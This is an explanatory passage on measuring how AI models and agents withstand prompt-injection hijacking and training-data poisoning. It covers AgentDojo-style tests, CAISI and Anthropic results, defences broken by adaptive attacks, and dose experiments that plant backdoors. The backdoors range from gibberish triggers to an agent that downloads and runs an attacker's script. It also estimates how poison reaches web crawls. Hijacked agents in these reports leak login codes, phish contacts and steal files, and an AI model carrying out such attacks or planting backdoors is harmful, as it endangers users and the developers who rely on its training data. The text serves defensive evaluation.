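The number of changed words is a poor measure of an attack on a language model, because deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewording the whole instruction may leave its effect unchanged. Testers therefore fix the attacker's goal and measure how many attempts and how much knowledge of the target the attacker needs to reach it on different kinds of task.

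### Setting up a hijacking test

AgentDojo, a public test bed from ETH Zurich, simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the chat program Slack and a bank, and gives the agent tools to work in each. A test of the mail agent on the same pattern would run as follows:

1. Give the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the morning's email.
2. Plant an instruction in something the agent has to read for that task.
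3. Define the attacker's goal as an event in the simulated environment, such as a message sent to an address outside the company, and have a program check for it.
4. Let the attacker try again, many times, with the chance to see what the agent did and rewrite the text.
5. Record whether the agent also finished the user's task, and run the same tasks without any attack.
6. Report the results separately for each place where the agent works, such as a mailbox, a code repository or a web browser.

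If the agent never opens the hostile email, the run looks like resistance even though the agent never saw the attack. For its browser tests, Anthropic selects only environments where the agent is certain to see the planted text. Checking whether the attacker's goal was met also needs care. Some tests grade only the agent's next action, and *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, from the software security company Snyk, points out that these miss a harmful action that comes three steps later or achieves the same result with a different tool.

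Step 5 is necessary because an agent can avoid every hijack by stopping work whenever it meets something odd. A chatbot can rightly refuse a user who asks for something harmful, but an agent that meets a planted instruction has to ignore it and still use the genuine material around it. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports three figures: the attack success rate, the share of user tasks completed under attack, and the share completed without one. Suppose that in 100 attacked runs a mail agent is hijacked 4 times and finishes the user's task 70 times, and that it finishes 80 of 100 tasks when nobody attacks. Its attack success rate is 4%, and the attacks lower its task completion rate by 10 percentage points.

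He and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "adaptive", the word used in step 4. Machine-learning researchers usually mean an attacker who knows how the defence works, while security engineers usually mean one who learns from each attempt. The fraudster in the mail company's requirement is adaptive in both senses, since they know the product and see the agent's replies. Replaying a fixed list of hostile texts doesn't test against either kind of attacker.

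### From 11% to 81%

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured how much the choice of attack matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes a test of agents running on an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks much better than its predecessor had, and the strongest of them succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then organised a red-teaming exercise, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team wrote new attacks for this model using some of the workspace tasks, then tried them on others it had set aside. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

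The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, which they were not designed for, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the company they target. The model had not changed between the two measurements, so anyone who relied on the 11% would have overestimated its tolerance.

CAISI also looked at what the agent did once hijacked. It took five attacker goals:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
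- downloading and running a malicious program
- passing on a two-factor login code
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day
- stealing and deleting the user's five largest files, then demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, but some goals had rates well above that and others well below. Attempts to run the malicious program often succeeded, and running it can make almost any other attack possible. Attempts to steal the files succeeded less often but would do great harm when they did. An owner who saw only the average would not know how often each attack succeeded or how much harm it could do.

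When CAISI repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have worked at least once. About a fifth never did, so attacks on some combinations of task and goal keep failing when repeated, while others succeed within a few tries. Extrapolating from a single-attempt rate, as in the comparison of vendors A and B, can therefore overstate the danger on some tasks and understate it on others.

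### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

CAISI tested a model without special protection, whereas *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that developers were testing such defences with either fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated attacks not tailored to the defence.

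All their attacks repeat the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one comes to the goal, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The team searched in four ways:

- **Gradients.** The attacker uses the model's weights, as projected gradient descent does for images. Text consists of whole tokens, however, so the attacker has to replace each calculated improvement with the nearest real token, which may not improve anything. Nasr and colleagues found these methods unreliable.
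- **Reinforcement learning.** A second language model writes the attacks, and training adjusts its weights to make successful kinds of text more likely.
- **Genetic search.** The attacker keeps a pool of texts, and a language model rewrites the more successful ones over many generations.
- **People.** More than 500 participants in an online contest tried to break the defences by hand.

For each defence, the team chose the methods it expected to work best, and it checked the successes by hand to make sure that they were not merely errors in scoring. These are the highest success rates it reports for automated attacks:

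| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds wording optimised against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
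| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors | Above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input distracts a model from a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 95% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. For example, MetaSecAlign let through 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1%.

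The defences failed for different reasons. Extra wording in the prompt did not measurably change which kinds of attack worked. Training taught the models to resist the attacks in the training set, but not new ones. The detectors are small language models and can be fooled like other language models. Many of the texts that got past them looked like routine office notes, so a stricter detector would also have blocked genuine mail.

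MELON is a defense that relies on attackers not knowing its method. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the planted text probably caused it, not the user's request. An automated attack designed without knowledge of this method still succeeded in 76% of cases, because some of its texts happened to take effect only in the first run. An attacker who knew the method could aim for that result deliberately, and the success rate rose to 95%.

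People did better than the automated attacks. On a subset of scenarios that both tried, genetic search succeeded in 69% and the contest participants collectively succeeded in all of them. With images, by contrast, programs find damaging changes far better than people can. Thorough testing of language models is therefore expensive, because no automated attack on them yet gives a result that testers can treat as a minimum standard, as AutoAttack does for images.

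These results don't rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues tested each one on the tasks its own developers had used. They also don't give a tolerance, because the team allowed itself a great deal of computing, on the principle that a defence should not depend on the attacker having little. The mail company's budget is 200 messages per campaign, and a defence that fails after thousands of attempts might still meet a limit of 200. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. But a developer who reports 1% from a fixed list has not shown that the defence can tolerate 200 attempts, or even 20.

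### What fifteen rounds add

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses a much smaller budget. It has three leading language models attack three others in 21 scenarios. The attacking model has up to 15 rounds and can change its approach after seeing each response. The defender has no memory of earlier rounds.

Between 0% and 1% of attacks succeeded on the first message, depending on the defender, and between 8.3% and 19.0% had succeeded after 15 rounds. The scenarios, models and scoring were the same, so the whole increase came from letting the attacker continue. One attacking model is not enough to find the weaknesses. The three together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

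Attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3% of cases and against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 11.1%. Jain and colleagues treat these rates as equivalent, but the models' weaknesses differed sharply. In one scenario, attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus but only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini. Across all 21 scenarios, agreement between the rankings of the three models was 0.21, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. A company choosing a model for its mail agent therefore can't rely on an overall score, because the model with the better average may be more vulnerable when handling mail.

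### Anthropic's results during 2026

Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards break down attack success rates by the agent's working environment, the number of attempts and the safeguards in use, so readers can follow changes over the year.

The year's first figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and they differ widely between environments. VentureBeat reported that no attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards. In a graphical interface, where the agent reads the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

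The card for Claude Opus 5 compares it with three slightly older models on the same tests. The figures below are for models that write out their reasoning before acting, an option Anthropic calls extended thinking. Each cell shows how many scenarios an attack broke at least once, first without safeguards and then with them:

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts each | Graphical interface, 200 attempts each | Browser, 10 attempts each |
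|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 23, then 15 of 40 | 7, then 8 of 14 | 81, then 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 8, then 11 of 40 | 4, then 3 of 14 | 71, then 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 7, then 5 of 40 | 4, then 4 of 14 | 9, then 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 13, then 4 of 40 | 1, then 1 of 14 | 11, then 0 of 129 |

In the coding and graphical interface tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect what the agent's tools return and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The browser tests use auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Where the second number is higher than the first, as for Mythos 5 in coding, the difference is probably due to chance.

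Opus 5 is clearly more resistant than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. In the browser, the share of single attempts that succeeded without safeguards fell from 31.5% to 3.7%. Opus 4.6 is harder to compare. No attack succeeded against it in coding, while attacks on the later Opus 4.8 succeeded in more than half of the coding scenarios. The newer model may have been weaker, but a stronger attack or harder scenarios could also explain the difference. Models can be compared only if they were tested on the same version of a test.

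The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the last column, which is the result for Opus 5 with auto mode in Anthropic's own product, against attackers with 10 attempts per scenario. Without auto mode, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and in 15 when the model did not reason first. With auto mode, attacks on the earlier Opus 4.8 had succeeded in only one scenario, so most of the protection in the browser came from the safeguards rather than the model. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a company that builds its own agent on the model without these safeguards.

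The mail company's requirement allows an attacker with 200 attempts to succeed in at most 1 campaign in 20, or 5%. Anthropic's coding tests also allow 200 attempts. Opus 5 failed in 13 of 40 scenarios without safeguards, or about 33%, and in 4 of 40 with probes, or 10%. In the graphical interface it failed in 1 of 14, or about 7%. If reading mail were as risky as these tasks, none of these results would meet the requirement. The browser test can't show whether Opus 5 meets it, because that test stops at 10 attempts.

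The attackers in these tests are stronger than real ones in some ways and weaker in others. They practise on the exact scenarios used to measure them, and nobody locks them out after repeated failures. Anthropic calls this a "deliberately permissive threat model". In the coding test, however, the attacking program had trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. Attacks tailored to Opus 5 might do considerably better, as did those that CAISI's team wrote for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic planned to offer outsiders rewards for attacking Opus 5 directly, but was still setting up that programme when it published the card.

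Averages over attempts can also mislead. In the graphical interface, 15 of the 2,800 attempts on Opus 5 (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The attacker therefore succeeded in 7.5% of attempts on that task and in none on the other 13. If the owner's agent performs the vulnerable task every day, the 0.54% average far understates the risk.

Reasoning before acting has no consistent effect on how often attacks succeed. On Opus 4.8, it lowered the success rate per attempt from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser. An owner should therefore look for results with the reasoning setting that the agent will use.

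Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. However, when the model worked as an agent without added safeguards, it refused malicious requests from its own users at the lowest rate of the models tested. Resistance to planted instructions and refusal of harmful requests are separate properties, so a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

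Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards address what users ask for, so they can't replace a test with planted text, and neither can general ability. Mythos 5, an earlier model in this line, had the best result to date on an outside prompt-injection benchmark when Anthropic released it, but without safeguards it failed in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios.

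### Comparing developers

The Opus 5 card also compares Claude with other developers' models, on a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. These are the chances that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts:

| Model | Developer's safeguards | Success within 15 attempts |
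|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Off | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Unknown | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Unknown | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Unknown | 43.9% |

Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards but reached the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. This difference can't explain Claude's lead, since any safeguards would have lowered the other models' attack success rates. The attacks came from a contest in which participants had targeted Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, so people wrote some of them while attacking that model. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing Gemini's result with the rest.

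The comparison doesn't cover OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Google's Gemini 4, and it can't be used to predict their results. OpenAI's rate fell only from 20.8% to 20.0% between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while Anthropic's fell by almost two thirds between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The size of Claude's lead also depends on the test. Jain and colleagues, who used live attackers instead of a list, found little difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

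Figures from different developers' own reports are as hard to compare as those of vendors A and B, because attack success rates depend on how attacks are counted and how many are allowed. For Opus 5 in coding, the rate is 0.56% when counted by attempt and 33% when counted by scenario. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 63% at a hundred. One developer may also test the bare model while another tests the finished product, and each chooses which tests to publish.

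### Attack lists that wear out

Gray Swan's benchmark replaced an older one, Agent Red Teaming, which Anthropic retired because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. A list of attacks loses its value even if nobody cheats, because developers train new models to resist known attacks. The scores then bunch together near zero, and the test no longer distinguishes a model that resists attacks in general from one that resists only the attacks on the list.

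The new benchmark is also a list of attacks, which participants found against leading models in its 28 scenarios. It builds on an earlier contest. Dziemian (2026) of Gray Swan reports that 464 people in that contest made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models without the user noticing, and that they succeeded at least once against every model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks which worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round.

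A new model that is more resistant than every model the participants attacked will be tested only on attacks developed against weaker models, which are the least likely to transfer. The 2.0% for Opus 5 is therefore closer in kind to CAISI's 11% than to its 81%. It is good evidence that Opus 5 resists attacks written for other models, but weaker evidence that it would resist attacks developed against Opus 5 itself. Gray Swan can keep the list useful by adding attacks on each new generation of models, but scores from different years would then not be comparable.

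### Thousands of copies of one attack

A longer list doesn't necessarily test more. Developers now use language models to generate attacks by the thousand, and train their agents to resist the ones that work. He and colleagues compared two published tools for generating attacks, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each tool attacked two small language models on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then retrained each model on each tool's successful attacks in two ways: by imitation of correct behaviour, and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for finishing the user's task without being hijacked. Finally they tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 other tasks and recorded the worst result:

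| Model | Training method | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith had supplied the larger collection of attacks for both models. On Qwen3-4B it found 7,132 successful attacks, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282, and succeeded on about twice as many of the practice tasks. Yet its collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons.

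"Three out of four" overstates the evidence, because only one of the gaps is large and the others amount to one or two tasks. On Llama the collections were almost the same size, 1,783 and 1,671, so that half of the experiment hardly tests the effect of size. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also notes that the researchers picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already broke them on the unprotected Qwen model. The results show that thousands of additional successful attacks can fail to make training better, but not that more attacks make it worse.

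He and his colleagues suspect that the tools repeat themselves. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already complete, it earns its reward by using that trick on task after task. Both tools include a measure to encourage variety, but it is based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

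To check, the researchers had a language model describe how each successful attack worked, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques, and a language model scored how well these explained attacks from an unrelated source, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a tool kept discovering new techniques, its score should have risen as it collected more attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen and 0.35 on Llama, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. The researchers' own tool, which they rewarded for finding new techniques, reached about 0.60 on Qwen and 0.77 on Llama. The scores have the usual weaknesses of language model judgments, but the difference is large.

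*AutoPI* (2026) offers a simpler measure called coverage, the share of known attack techniques that succeeded at least once, which a tester can report beside the success rate. Suppose there are 20 known techniques and 100 scenarios. An attacker who breaks 90 scenarios with a single technique has a success rate of 90% and coverage of 5%. One who breaks 60 scenarios with 12 techniques scores 60% on both. The first result is enough to show that the system is unsafe, but the developer learns far more from the second about what to repair. Coverage includes only known techniques, so a high figure doesn't mean that the search is complete.

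Fixed attacks succeeded less than half a percent of the time, on average, against the agents that He and colleagues trained on their more varied collection. Attackers who could rewrite their texts about 250 times still broke up to 4 of the 40 tasks. The training did not make the agents overcautious, and the Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% before. Imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, by contrast, had cut the Llama model's completion rate from 40% to 15%. That model was hijacked less often than before partly because it did less of its users' work. The mail company, which requires an agent to complete 95% of ordinary tasks, would have rejected it whatever its attack success rate.

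## Measuring how much poisoned training data a model can absorb

Testers measure a model's tolerance to poisoned training data by poisoning copies of the model themselves, in rising doses.

### How a few samples change a model

Suppose the ransomware scanner again has the extra input *c*, which is 1 only for files with a certain rare string, but *c*'s weight starts at zero and changes only through training. After each training file, the algorithm adjusts every weight in proportion to both the error and that weight's input. Since *c* is 0 in clean files, training on any number of them leaves its weight unchanged.

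An attacker now submits ransomware that contains the string and gets it labelled harmless. If each such file lowers the weight on *c* by 0.05 (an invented figure), 70 files lower it to −3.5. Adding the string to the original ransomware then reduces its score from 3.5 to 0, so it passes. Seventy files are enough whether the training set holds 10,000 files or 10 million. The poisoned files also lower the weight on encryption calls, but correctly labelled ransomware raises that weight again. To keep it down, the attacker would need a substantial share of the data.

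In real training, the adjustments shrink as the error shrinks, and each weight in a language model affects how it handles many strings, so later clean text can gradually undo the damage.

If a database contains 70 false records, it returns them to anyone who looks them up and handles every other record as before. Deleting the false records repairs the database completely, but deleting 70 poisoned files from a training set after training doesn't change the model, so the developer has to retrain it. Some conventional software also derives its behaviour from data, such as a mail filter that blocks any address ten users have reported. But the filter's owner can read the rule, see that it tolerates nine false reports, and delete false reports from the data.

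### A dose experiment

The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose an unwanted behaviour and a trigger, and define success.
2. Train copies of the model on the same clean data with different doses of poison, including none.
3. Give each copy the trigger and record how often the behaviour appears.
4. Give it ordinary inputs and compare its work with that of the unpoisoned copy.
5. Give it near-miss triggers, which look like the real one but differ from it.
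6. Repeat with new random seeds, which change the starting weights or the order of the data, and plot success against dose.

Testing the model on ordinary inputs shows whether routine checks would reveal the poison. Testing it on near-miss triggers, which are phrases similar to the real trigger, shows how precise the backdoor is. A backdoor that also responds to similar phrases will sometimes go off by accident, giving the model's owner a chance to find it. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) add two measures, which are how well the behaviour persists through later training and how well the poisoned data and the finished model escape detection. They warn that some researchers use "stealthiness" to mean escaping detection, while others use it to mean needing only a small dose of poison.

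Suppose the trigger may work in at most 5% of trials, and a tester gets these invented success rates:

| Poisoned documents | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| 100 | 3% | 41% | 6% |
| 200 | 88% | 95% | 91% |

Two of the three copies fail at 100 poisoned documents, so the tolerance lies between 50 and 100. A tester who had used only the first seed would have placed it between 100 and 200. The average at 100 documents, 17%, does not represent the result for any single copy. The measured tolerance is an upper estimate, like the result of an attack on inputs, because better-written poison might need fewer documents.

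### The 250-document study

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to run this experiment. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on the standard amount of text, 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations of model size and data, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, with three random seeds for each number.

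The unwanted behaviour was writing gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers gave each model 300 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is. A perplexity of 200 means each token was roughly as hard to guess as a pick from 200 equally likely ones. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

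With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. With 100 documents it failed. The tolerance to this particular poison therefore lies between 100 and 250 documents for all four sizes, although 250 documents are a very different share of the data in each:

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
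| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger of three Latin words. They taught it to Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming training from a copy saved halfway through. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples switched language about equally often, whatever the share. Each poisoned sample was less effective when many were packed into one batch, the group of samples from which training computes a single adjustment.

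Poisoning didn't change how Pythia handled ordinary text. In one set of runs, it also made the model switch language on some inputs that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon corrected this, but the response to the real trigger faded slowly. A backdoor may therefore be harder to find if the attacker's documents appear early in training.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch language, and 50 to 90 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 80% for every size of data set. The formula they fitted to these GPT-3.5 results is

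success rate = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*)

where *n* is the size of the data set and *β* the number of poisoned samples in it. By this formula, going from 1,000 samples to 100,000 raises the number an attacker needs by about five. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, matters much more. With 1,000 samples, a success rate of 80% took about 20 poisoned samples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest.

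Training on clean data weakened the backdoors. The success rate declined slowly in Pythia, while in Llama it fell almost to zero when 100,000 clean samples followed the poisoned ones. Training aimed at the backdoor's behaviour worked much faster. A hundred German questions with English answers cut the success rate in the poisoned GPT-3.5 to below 30%, and 2,000 brought Pythia's close to zero. The researchers could write these examples because they knew that their backdoor produced German. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't write examples against it and has to rely on general safety training, which may not cover it.

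### Documents or percentages

Suppose a developer adds 71 of these poisoned documents to the training data of a 600-million-weight model and finds no backdoor. At an average of 1,680 tokens each, the documents make up 0.001% of the data, so the developer reports that the model tolerates 0.001% poison. The same share of the 13-billion-weight model's data is about 1,550 documents, six times the number that planted the backdoor. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant, the percentage a model can tolerate falls as the data set grows, and a percentage measured on a small model will make a large one look far safer than it is.

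Percentages do suit general damage, where poisoned and clean text push the same weights in different directions. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models on data with different shares of random poison, larger than those in studies of backdoors, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed

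Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

where *ε* is the poisoned share and *C* and *a* are fitted numbers. If *a* were 1.5, doubling the share would multiply the damage by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Both fitted numbers changed with model size and length of training, so even here a small model's result doesn't carry over directly to a large one.

### More harmful behaviours

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Anthropic, which took part in the 250-document study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. The largest model in the study was also much smaller than today's leading models, and none of the 72 went through the full training that turns a language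 model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and whether it would survive later training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. This later training was clean and consisted of imitating good answers, learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download a script from the attacker's website and run it, which would let the attacker do almost anything on the machine.

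In the strongest attack, poison made up 0.1% of the training tokens, spread over about 500,000 documents. The trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic", so a user at the targeted company could set it off without the attacker sending anything. For 92.7% of prompts, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string planted in material the agent read, the largest agent did so for 10.5% of prompts. Without the trigger, poisoned agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and unpoisoned agents never did.

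The result depended heavily on the form of the poison. The 92.7% came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. Imitation chat transcripts, which earlier studies had used, gave 3.2% at the same dose, so a tester who had tried only transcripts would have greatly overestimated the agent's tolerance. Results also varied by seed. The 10.5% is an average over three seeds, one of which gave 20.0%.

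With fewer poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues tested only the rare string. It worked on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents, ten times the 250 that were enough for gibberish, and on 0.8% with 50,000. Each figure comes from a single run, so the higher rate with fewer documents is probably due to chance. The results still show that 250 documents is not a general threshold, and that testers have to measure tolerance separately for each behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained all three models on the same amount of clean text, so the experiment doesn't test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grow.

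Planted opinions survived less well. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that included short questions and answers favouring one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often each model rated the favourable answer as more likely than the same answer with the names swapped. In the largest model, poison at 0.1% of tokens raised this figure by 19.0 percentage points, but only 2.6 points remained after ordinary fine-tuning. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with the attack working best on the largest model. The two experiments differ in both the planted behaviour and the later training, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible.

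When 0.001% of training tokens were poisoned, the effect before fine-tuning was 3.0 points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest. The largest model trained on 20 times as much text, so its training data contained 20 times as much poison. We would expect this increase if the amount of poison matters more than its share, though the models also differed in size.

### Getting poison into web data

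Graf and colleagues also estimated how easily an outsider could get text into training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the 181,857 web pages they examined. When they replaced comments in stored copies of these pages with poison, 71.9% of it survived the step that extracts plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%.

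To get 250 poisoned pages into the data, an attacker who tried pages at random would need about 190,000 attempts. An attacker who tried only pages with comment sections would need about 250 / (0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 comments. A program that posts automatically could make either number of attempts. But these estimates don't account for spam protection on the live sites, and the 250-document result doesn't directly apply to the planted comments, which averaged 37.5 words, because it came from gibberish documents that averaged 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training, which removed gibberish attacks but left about two thirds of the planted opinions.

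Opponents of AI already publish poisoned training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Poison Fountain, a service that gives web crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. Of 164 code samples checked by hand, 66.5% had defects such as reversed logic. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. The filters check form rather than correctness. For one set of nonsense pages, removing the full stops at the ends of paragraphs cut the share that passed a text filter from 91.9% to 16.4%.

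Zhang and colleagues have so far traced little of this material into training data. Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers take text from, stored 564 different documents from three such sites in the first half of 2026, and only 14 came from Poison Fountain. The researchers also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a training set built from Common Crawl, and found one page of nonsense from a site designed to trap crawlers. They didn't measure whether any of this material changed a model.

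### Testing without retraining a large model

Most organisations can't train one large model, let alone dozens of poisoned copies. They can poison small models instead, as long as they fix the number of poisoned documents and not their percentage of the training data. The attack on agents worked better on larger models, so a tolerance measured on small models may be too high for the model the developer uses. A developer who has saved copies from earlier in training can also resume training from one for a few hundred steps, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia.

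Another way to save computing is to put several experiments into one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten at once in models of up to 2.7 billion weights, altering 1.8% of the training data. They reproduced an earlier poisoning result, in which a trigger makes the model repeat its prompt. Together, the ten experiments hardly affected the model's overall performance. The method suits research models but not models meant for release, because the planted backdoor would remain after the experiment.

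A company that only fine-tunes someone else's model can run the whole dose experiment on its own data. Suppose the mail company fine-tunes its agent on 10,000 old emails. It can train copies with 10, 20, 50 and 100 poisoned emails added, using the same learning rate as for the real agent. If the tolerance is 20 and an outsider could have added 200 emails to the collection, the margin is −180, and the company has to restrict where the emails come from. The experiment doesn't show whether the model already had a backdoor when the company downloaded it, so the company has to search for backdoors separately.

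Checking data sources reduces the amount of poisoned data an attacker can get into the training set. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what outsiders have added. For code, Zhang and colleagues recommend checking that the functions it calls exist and that the program does what it should. Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that text seen late in training has the most influence on the finished model, so there is reason to save the most carefully checked sources for the end.

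### The cost of resisting poison

A language model that ignored anything found in fewer than 500 documents would resist the gibberish attack, which uses 250 poisoned documents, but it would also miss every fact found in fewer than 500. Methods that limit the influence of rare data, including voting among models trained on separate parts of the training data, tend to reduce accuracy for this reason.

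Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studied a penalty that makes an image classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input, such as a trigger in one corner. Training minimises

*L* + (*κ*/2) × ‖∇ₓ*L*‖²

where *L* is the usual loss, ∇ₓ*L* its gradient with respect to the pixels, and *κ* the strength of the penalty. For a simplified model of a neural network, Granziol proved that a larger *κ* always makes the model fit its training data less closely. Experiments on small photographs, with 2% of them poisoned, gave these results after 90 and 450 passes through the data:

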